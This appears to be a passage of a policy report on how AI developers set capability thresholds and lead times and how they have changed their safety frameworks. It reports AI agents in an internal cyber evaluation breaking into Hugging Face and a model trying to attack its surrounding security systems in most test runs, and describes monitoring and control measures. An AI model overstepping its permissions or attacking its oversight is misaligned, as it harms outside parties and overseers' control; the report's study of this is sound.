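Trials with people come closer to the harm that biological thresholds describe, but they can be just as hard to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. The other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used non-pathogenic materials to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

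The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a trigger were set at an uplift of 1.2 times, the main result would fall below it and the pooled estimate above it. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but a developer could dispute it because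 Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial.

The results also depended on how the analysis handled people who dropped out. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the full AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the trial's standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference met the standard. A trigger defined as a significant improvement on cell culture would have fired only in the second analysis.

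The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, so its main result does not show that the models gave beginners no help, though a developer could easily present it that way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They interpret their results as a modest benefit and warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst case. Some participants may not have known how to use the models effectively, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A trial of this length could take up much of a developer's lead time.

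### Scoring rules, intervals and lower triggers

Developers can rule out many convenient interpretations of test results by fixing the scoring rules before they see any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends choosing thresholds that are fairly easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and working out beforehand every kind of output that would count as a pass. For the tests above, the rules would need to specify the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, and how to treat cheating and missing data. If two harnesses are available, the developer could commit to running both and using the higher score.

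METR had a standard rule for cheating and still couldn't get a robust estimate, so the rules also need to cover inconclusive results. For a lower trigger that leads mainly to more testing, treating an inconclusive result as a breach would add little burden and remove a reason to run an uninformative test. Rules sometimes need to change for good reasons. After the biology trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the yield of virus that counted as success because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of a key material. They made the change before they knew who had used AI, which made it much harder to favour either result. An AI developer could similarly have someone who hasn't seen a model's scores decide any late changes.

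Reporting an interval shows when a result is too uncertain to tell whether a model is above or below the threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR reported a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a central estimate of 162 minutes. A four-hour (240-minute) trigger would fall between the central estimate and the top of the range, so the rule has to state which figure counts. A rule that declares a breach only when the whole interval is above the threshold helps developers who run small or careless tests, because those tests produce wide intervals. Requiring the whole interval to be below the threshold before a model passes gives the developer a reason to test more thoroughly. This second rule suits a lower trigger, where a false alarm does less harm.

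The trigger also has to be low enough to allow for measurement error. Suppose the upper limit is a 50% success rate on a simulated attack and the developer runs ten attempts. To catch a model at the limit at least 95% of the time, the developer has to set the trigger at two successes. That trigger would also flag about a quarter of models whose true success rate was only 10%. With 40 attempts, the developer could set the trigger at 15 successes, which would catch a model at the limit about 96% of the time and almost never flag the weaker models.

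An uncertainty interval based on repeated attempts covers only random variation, and weak elicitation can cause a much larger error. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon about sevenfold. A developer that tests with the smaller budget would therefore need a trigger at about 1 hour 10 minutes to detect models that reach an eight-hour limit with the larger one. That correction equals nearly three doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months at the pace AISI had measured with the smaller budget. The trigger would have to be lower still to allow any time to prepare.

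In the earlier task-length example, a developer needed a trigger of about 1 hour 40 minutes to get nine months' notice if the horizon doubled every four months. If its tests understated the horizon by the same factor of seven, the trigger would need to be about 14 minutes. Models would pass that long before they were dangerous, so the developer would do better to pay for larger tests. It would also have to keep increasing the budget, because tests understate the horizon by more as models get better at using extra computing.

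## What happened when models crossed lower levels

Since May 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each treated at least one model as having reached a lower level. Only OpenAI has since declared that a model reached the upper level for the same danger, so only one lead time is complete, and several others were still running in autumn 2026. In many of these cases, the developer wasn't sure the model had reached the level but acted because it couldn't rule that out.

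### Google's cyber alert

In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard exercises in Google's test of cyber ability, which set off the company's alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computation on reasoning, also reached the alert threshold. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). On two of those, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved, which was the more cautious choice in a test for dangerous capabilities.

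Once a model has completed almost all of a set of exercises, the set can't measure how much better the next model is. Google had expected this and worked with an outside company on 13 harder exercises, each simulating a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of them, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. The result is weaker evidence of how far below it was, because a model that got through most of the stages in every attack would also have scored zero. AISI's simulated network attack, by contrast, gives credit for each step.

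In the later reports, Google mainly responds with more cyber tests and continued safeguards. In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think. It found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think after accounting for the extra computation, and that even the results with large amounts of computation didn't suggest greater ability. AISI found large gains from bigger token budgets on its own hacking tasks, so the benefit of extra computation may depend heavily on how the model uses it.

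Google then skipped most of the full assessment for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, because it judged that the model was not materially more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in dangerous areas. It made an exception for cyber because, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), earlier models in the series had reached the cyber alert threshold. This is probably the clearest evidence that the alert changed what Google did, since the company treated the same model differently in an area with an alert and in areas without one.

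Gemini 3.7 Flash was still between the alert threshold and the cyber CCL in August 2026, about 14 months after the first alert. Google released it with updated safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. It gave trusted cyber defenders access first because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's safety assessment as "cannot rule out various thresholds". Since at least Gemini 3 Pro, Google's rule has been to apply the appropriate safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

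If the cyber CCL is one of those thresholds, about 15 months passed between the first alert and the first model that might have reached the CCL. The restricted release is consistent with the model having reached it, but Google might also restrict a model that it placed just below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is firmer about AI research, where it finds that AI is automating parts of the work but finds no significant end-to-end acceleration.

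### Google's CBRN alert

Google tests CBRN ability with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and with red-teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from 1 August 2025, was the first model to reach the CBRN alert threshold. At first Google couldn't rule out that it had also reached the CCL, but after further analysis the company concluded that it hadn't. If it had, the same model would have set off the warning and reached the limit, and Google would have had no lead time.

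The alert was gone by November, after Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under a new version of its framework and found it below the CBRN alert threshold. The new version focuses more directly on the harm a model would add in the world. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't seem to have been weaker at biology than Deep Think, since it scored higher on LAB-Bench and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The change is therefore probably due more to the new method than to the model. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place, so losing the alert had little immediate effect on users.

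Gemini 3.7 Flash triggered the alert again a year after Deep Think. Some of the red-teaming experts got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Google still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get some of the details. The need for steering is a sensible consideration, since the CCL concerns attackers with low or medium resources, who may not know how to steer the model.

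The same model hadn't reached the CBRN TCL, which Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence". This is surprising because Google sets its alert thresholds only marginally earlier than the CCL, so a model that reaches an alert threshold should normally have already passed the TCL, the level for lesser harm. Either the TCL and the CCL are very close together for CBRN, or this alert comes much earlier than the framework suggests. Either way, Google can't count on the TCL to give it extra notice.

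### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching High. Their scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. In December, 57 days before it first treated a model as High, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach that level. This was in effect an informal trigger set below High.

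| Date | Event | Days after the first High launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is planning for High | −57 |
| 5 February 2026 | First launch treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 156–158 |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 183 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold | 194 |
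| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | 204 |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra its first Critical model | 208 |

OpenAI's evidence for the first High launch was inconclusive. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company has no definitive proof that the model reaches High but can't rule it out. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). If Altman is right, the model crossed the lower level on or before 5 February, but the system card leaves open the possibility that a later model was the first to cross it. The 208 days are therefore the time between two decisions, and the time between the two levels of capability could be longer or shorter.

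The safeguards for High mostly concerned customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. People doing legitimate security work could apply for fuller access. OpenAI strengthened these protections with later launches and still placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

Agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical. Astra wasn't involved. A developer that expects serious unauthorised attacks only from models at the upper limit would not have expected this one.

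OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had used on released models at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were running in an evaluation inside the company. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run or test in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The High level had given the company five months to prepare, but its requirements centred on release, so an earlier warning with the same requirements might not have helped.

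OpenAI reached its provisional conclusion about Astra after a few days of new tests and expert assessments, and its firmer conclusion 25 days later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new set from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the Critical finding on all of this evidence. No single test score marks the upper level, so the date of the finding also depended on how long OpenAI wanted to keep investigating.

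OpenAI paused two kinds of work, only one of them clearly because of the threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, on 7 August, the company stopped internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, citing Astra's possible Critical capability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributes its general slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, so an outsider can't tell how much it would have slowed because of the threshold alone.

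Six months' warning didn't give OpenAI enough time to prepare all the development safeguards. On 18 August, it was still keeping a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until it could move them into more secure environments. An upper limit that covers development should make a developer pause work in this way when safeguards aren't ready.

OpenAI estimated that one safeguard, monitoring, added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. After 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

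By 1 September, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient to release Astra soon, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. On that test, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

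Those results support the case for release, although they come from the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Precautions in biology

Anthropic had acted on an unresolved test result before either of the other companies did. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out from its biology tests that Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters aimed at CBRN misuse, without establishing that the model had reached the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4,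 which it describes as generally less capable, under its existing safeguards.

In September 2026, 16 months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic considered that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the upper level, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in the meantime, so the two judgments were based on different wording.

OpenAI followed a similar course in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached High, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user, as High in biology, again as a precaution. It was still treating new models this way when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, and that rating was for cyber, so OpenAI went at least 13 months without declaring that a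 model had reached Critical in biology.

In five of the cases so far, the developer responded because it couldn't rule out that its model had reached a capability level. Google later decided that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN CCL, while OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical. The developers of the other three models, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, released them with the safeguards in place and didn't need to settle the question first.

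Acting when a level can't be ruled out in effect lowers the threshold by the amount of uncertainty in the tests, so developers gain less from testing badly. But the developer still decides what counts as ruling a level out, and it can commission more analysis if it dislikes the answer. Google had good reason to look again at Deep Think, but an outsider couldn't easily tell a careful second look from a search for a more convenient result.

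### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory provides a different kind of evidence, because it mostly tested models that other organisations had developed. Its July 2025 assessment found no model past a red line. The results for yellow lines differed by domain:

- No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research.
- Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and for strategic deception and scheming, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.
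- Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.
- The laboratory couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry.

The persuasion result came too late to be an early warning, because many of the models tested were already available to the public. The laboratory could report that models had crossed the line but couldn't require their developers to respond.

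Google also found that its models can influence people, but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its alert threshold for harmful manipulation. In a study with 610 people, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than a set of written arguments did on most measures, but the results weren't near the threshold. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a change in belief on one measure were 3.6 times those with the written arguments. The two organisations disagreed about how much influence should count as a warning.

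In cyber, by contrast, Google recorded its first alert shortly before the Shanghai assessment found every model in the green zone. The choice of models and the effort put into testing them may explain part of the difference, but the two warning thresholds clearly don't mark the same level of danger. Combining them into an industry-wide count of breaches would be misleading.

The assessment also gives no lead times, because it classifies many models at one moment and does not report when each developer's models first crossed a line. The later version 1.5 could have provided a second observation, but it uses harder cyberattack scenarios, so a model's zone could change because the test changed.

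### What the lead times can show

The table shows the observed lead times. Where the upper level hadn't been crossed, it gives the time up to the latest assessment described above, excluding Argon because it is unclear which thresholds Argon may have reached.

| Case | Lower level first recorded | Main action | Upper level | Observed lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber | Mid-2025 | More frequent tests, safeguards | Not reached by August 2026 | At least 14 months |
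| Google, CBRN | August 2025; absent in November; recorded again in August 2026 | Safeguards kept and updated | Briefly not ruled out in 2025; not reached by August 2026 | At least 12 months |
| OpenAI, cyber | 5 February 2026, as a precaution | Refusals, monitoring, restricted access | Not ruled out on 7 August; declared on 1 September 2026 | 183 or 208 days |
| OpenAI, biology | July 2025, as a precaution | Safeguards on release | Not declared by 1 September 2026 | At least 13 months |
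| Anthropic, biology | May 2025, as a precaution | ASL-3 safeguards | CB-2 not reached by September 2026 | At least 16 months |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025, several domains | No power over most of the developers | No red line crossed in 2025 | Cannot be measured |

OpenAI's 208 days, the only completed case, is probably shorter than the average lead time, because when several waits begin at about the same time, the short ones finish first. Including the unfinished cases still leaves the average very uncertain. The five company cases add up to about 62 months of waiting, with one arrival at the upper level. Even if arrivals happened at a constant rate across companies and dangers, which they surely don't, the 95% interval for the average wait would run from about 11 months to about 200 years.

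The developer in the earlier worked example needed nine months between the trigger and the limit. Four of the five company cases have lasted longer than that. OpenAI's cyber case lasted only about seven months, and the company had to stop some of its work. One case can't confirm the example's figures, but it shows that a developer can run out of lead time even after months of preparation.

The companies supplied nearly all of this evidence. They chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided when to publish. Outside groups also tested Gemini 3 Pro, but Google reports only short summaries of their findings. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that it often gives scores without enough information to tell what they mean. The table also omits any breach that went unrecorded, so readers can't tell from it how often developers detect breaches or hide them.

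Nobody can observe what these companies would have done without a lower level. OpenAI might have added cyber safeguards in February 2026 anyway, because its models were getting better at hacking and customers would have blamed it for misuse. Google's extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and they show an effect on testing at one company. A better comparison would need similar developers, some with a lower level and some without, but the leading companies all have frameworks of some kind and face many of the same pressures.

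The cases also provide little evidence about whether developers would record a breach that prevented a release. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that reached lower levels, usually with safeguards they had already started to build. Astra is the best evidence that a company will report a breach that harms its business, since OpenAI declared it Critical despite weeks of delay. But OpenAI did so soon after the Hugging Face incident had drawn attention to its internal work, when hiding a dangerous capability would have been unusually risky. A developer under less scrutiny might have weighed the consequences differently.

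## Changed thresholds and disputed compliance

Nobody outside a company can count the breaches it didn't record, but anyone can read the changes it makes to its published rules. Developers often have good reasons for these changes, since they wrote many of the thresholds before any model came near them. They can also change a rule because a model is about to break it. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

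- Did the developer know or strongly suspect the test result when it made the change?
- Did the change loosen its duties or tighten them?
- Did it publish reasons that outsiders can check?
- Did anyone outside the company review the change?

Loosening a rule after seeing a result rarely settles whether a developer is gaming its rules, because honest developers also do this when the result suggests that a threshold was in the wrong place. Suppose a developer that games its rules would make a late, loosening change 80% of the time, and an honest one 40% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of gaming at 20% should raise it only to 33% after seeing such a change. Published reasons can change the estimate further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, warns that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening when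 a company gives no change log or rationale.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google can respond to an alert by "updating the alert threshold" if the model is still far from the CCL. By design, this change happens after the result is known, and it would almost certainly raise the threshold, because otherwise the same model would keep triggering the alert. Google may consult outside experts about how close the model is to the CCL, but it doesn't commit to announcing the new threshold or having outsiders review it.

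The clause is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. Google doesn't seem to have used it to drop its cyber alert, since the company was still reporting that alert in August 2026.

Google's rewording of its levels deserves more suspicion. Google published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the model card that recorded its first CBRN alert. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the new version replaced specific descriptions of dangerous CBRN help with "uplift in reference scenarios". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one, and dropped a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The paper found no clear justification for these changes. In its later change log, Google describes six changes for version 3.1 but gives only a date for version 3.0.

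Google's next frontier model no longer had the CBRN alert. That sequence is what gaming would look like, but Google gained little because it kept the safeguards and the alert later returned.

### Allowances for what competitors do

Version 3.0 also added a provision letting Google take into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Several companies have similar provisions. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and OpenAI's framework includes a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

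Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. The first company can argue that dropping to 80% would add little risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model. The rival can then cite the first company's weaker safeguards to justify its own. Each release adds little risk compared with what is already available, but neither company has a reason to raise its safeguards to 95%.

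*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports the Frontier Model Forum's defence that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a real problem, and a company that honestly uses an exception it announced in advance isn't gaming its thresholds. Anthropic's version also had a useful check, because the company promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Without a duty like that, outsiders may not find out that a company has used the exception.

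### xAI's missing thresholds

The events most suggestive of gaming involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

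The August version was weaker in other ways. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and no longer committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards. It had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results.

The thresholds had appeared only in a draft, and there is no public evidence of why xAI removed them. xAI's policy still uses quantitative benchmarks, and METR names xAI and Magic, a smaller AI developer, as the two companies whose policies rely on them most heavily. But a threshold removed a month after a model passes it offers no protection, whatever the reason for removing it.

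### Anthropic's security standard and staff survey

Anthropic changed its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. The earlier ASL-3 security standard did not require Anthropic to protect its model weights against insiders working for a state. The new standard also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. In the revised policy, Anthropic still promised controls against most insider threats and said it would strengthen them as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4.

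Anthropic may have concluded that the old standard was unrealistic, since staff who work with the weights are very hard to guard against. This would be more believable if Anthropic had narrowed the standard months earlier. The change kept the threshold the same but altered what Anthropic had to do on reaching it, so Anthropic could apply ASL-3 as a precaution with fewer demands to meet.

A second dispute concerns a threshold for automating AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, did so well on the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 staff. Some initially answered that the model could already replace such a researcher, or soon could with better tools. Anthropic questioned those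 people again and concluded that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic said these respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also expected such judgements to become more ambiguous. The explanation is plausible, and people who use a model every day may know more about its limits than a saturated test can show. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers pointed to a breach, so the follow-up could only move the result away from a breach. The other respondents might also have misunderstood the question. It would have been fairer to question all 16 again, or to have an outsider do it.

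### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in the same month and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had not defined the safeguards a model would need at ASL-4, so under the old promise it might soon have had to pause if a model crossed the next threshold.

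The change loosened Anthropic's duties, but no model was publicly known to have triggered a pause. Anthropic explained its reasoning publicly and at length, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts this with the unexplained changes at other companies. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes. The trust sits outside the board, but Anthropic created it, so consulting it was at best a partial outside review.

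Critics can fairly call this a broken promise, but it is a poor example of gaming because Anthropic weakened the rule openly and the change didn't hide a breach. Recording a breach now has milder consequences for Anthropic, so the company may even have become more likely to record one, though the public gets less protection when it does.

### OpenAI's two revisions

OpenAI's original framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical and moved persuasion out of the framework. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it kept these two levels because each leads to specific commitments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, concedes that every decent model would have been at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

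At the time, OpenAI had already described its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Outsiders lost the lower warning level just before OpenAI reached the next one. But OpenAI was already free to release Medium models, so dropping the level didn't let it avoid any safeguards.

OpenAI announced the second revision on 18 August 2026, 11 days after disclosing that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company made the change because models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. This only partly explains the revision, since OpenAI had already revised the document in 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,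 Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's practice was becoming stricter, although the timing of its threshold change invites suspicion. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists tighter isolation of risky work, continuous security testing and controls to discourage deception during training. The August announcement left open whether the new thresholds would be higher or lower. Two weeks later, OpenAI also declared Astra Critical, which it would have had good reason not to do if it were changing the rules to escape that label.

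OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allows OpenAI to resume development once it has written those measures down, although the framework elsewhere also requires safeguards during development.

There is also a dispute about who was left to apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

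### Was Critical crossed in July?

Some experts thought that OpenAI had already reached the Critical level before it tested Astra. One way a model can reach that level is by carrying out a novel attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading.

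Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute that the models had reached Critical. The other route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical and pointed to an ongoing review. It later called Astra its first Critical model, so it must have judged that the earlier ones fell short. Both positions are defensible under the wording, which leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as a novel strategy or a well-defended target.

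### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at the High cyber level. OpenAI accepted that it should treat the model as High, so the dispute was about what the framework required at that level.

Both sides can find support in the text of OpenAI's framework. Its list of requirements for a High cyber model includes safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. However, the risk description beside that list mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability.

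OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when the two occur together, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and internal experts agreed, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Calvin replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

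OpenAI used two standards of proof for the same model. In cyber, it applied safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High capability threshold. For autonomy, it treated the lack of demonstrated capability as enough reason to omit safeguards. The cyber standard would probably have required safeguards for autonomy too. OpenAI may have meant the rule this way from the start, but it published the clarification only after it had a model to which the rule applied.

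Calling the model High at all also left room for judgement. OpenAI required a model to pass "canary thresholds" on three kinds of cyber test. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. It scored 87% on the benchmark linked to that skill, while the newer model scored 90%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but such a small difference shows how easily a model near a threshold could end up on either side.

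The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a wider pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its list is better evidence that they happen than of how often companies comply. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston asked where the missing safeguards were, because the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Their behaviour makes OpenAI's February defence much harder to reuse, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because they were later models.

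### How little the frameworks pin down

Many of these disputes are possible because the rules are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured this by grading 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and the four areas count equally. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something.

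Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from across the group would have scored only 54%.

Quantitative capability thresholds were rare, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on them. Companies typically referred to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI did better by defining one Critical threshold as making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed.

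The scores were low partly because the researchers applied a demanding standard from much older industries. They graded only the frameworks, so the scores don't account for good unpublished practices or broken promises. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how safely each company behaves, but they do show how much the published rules leave to the company's judgement. METR compared the same 12 companies' policies and found capability thresholds in nine and a procedure for updating the policy in all 12.

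### How much of this is gaming

Outside review hardly separates the cases, because companies' own leaders usually have the final say. The table compares them on the other three questions.

| Change or reading | Timing | Effect on duties | Published reasons | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: moving an alert threshold | After an alert, by design | Looser in practice | General conditions | Discretion |
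| Google: version 3.0 | Seven weeks after the first CBRN alert | Less precise | No clear ones | Cannot tell |
| Competitor clauses | Written in advance | Looser | Some | Discretion |
| xAI: thresholds removed | A month after Grok 4 exceeded them | Looser | No clear ones | Gaming suspected |
| Anthropic: security standard | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Brief | Cannot tell |
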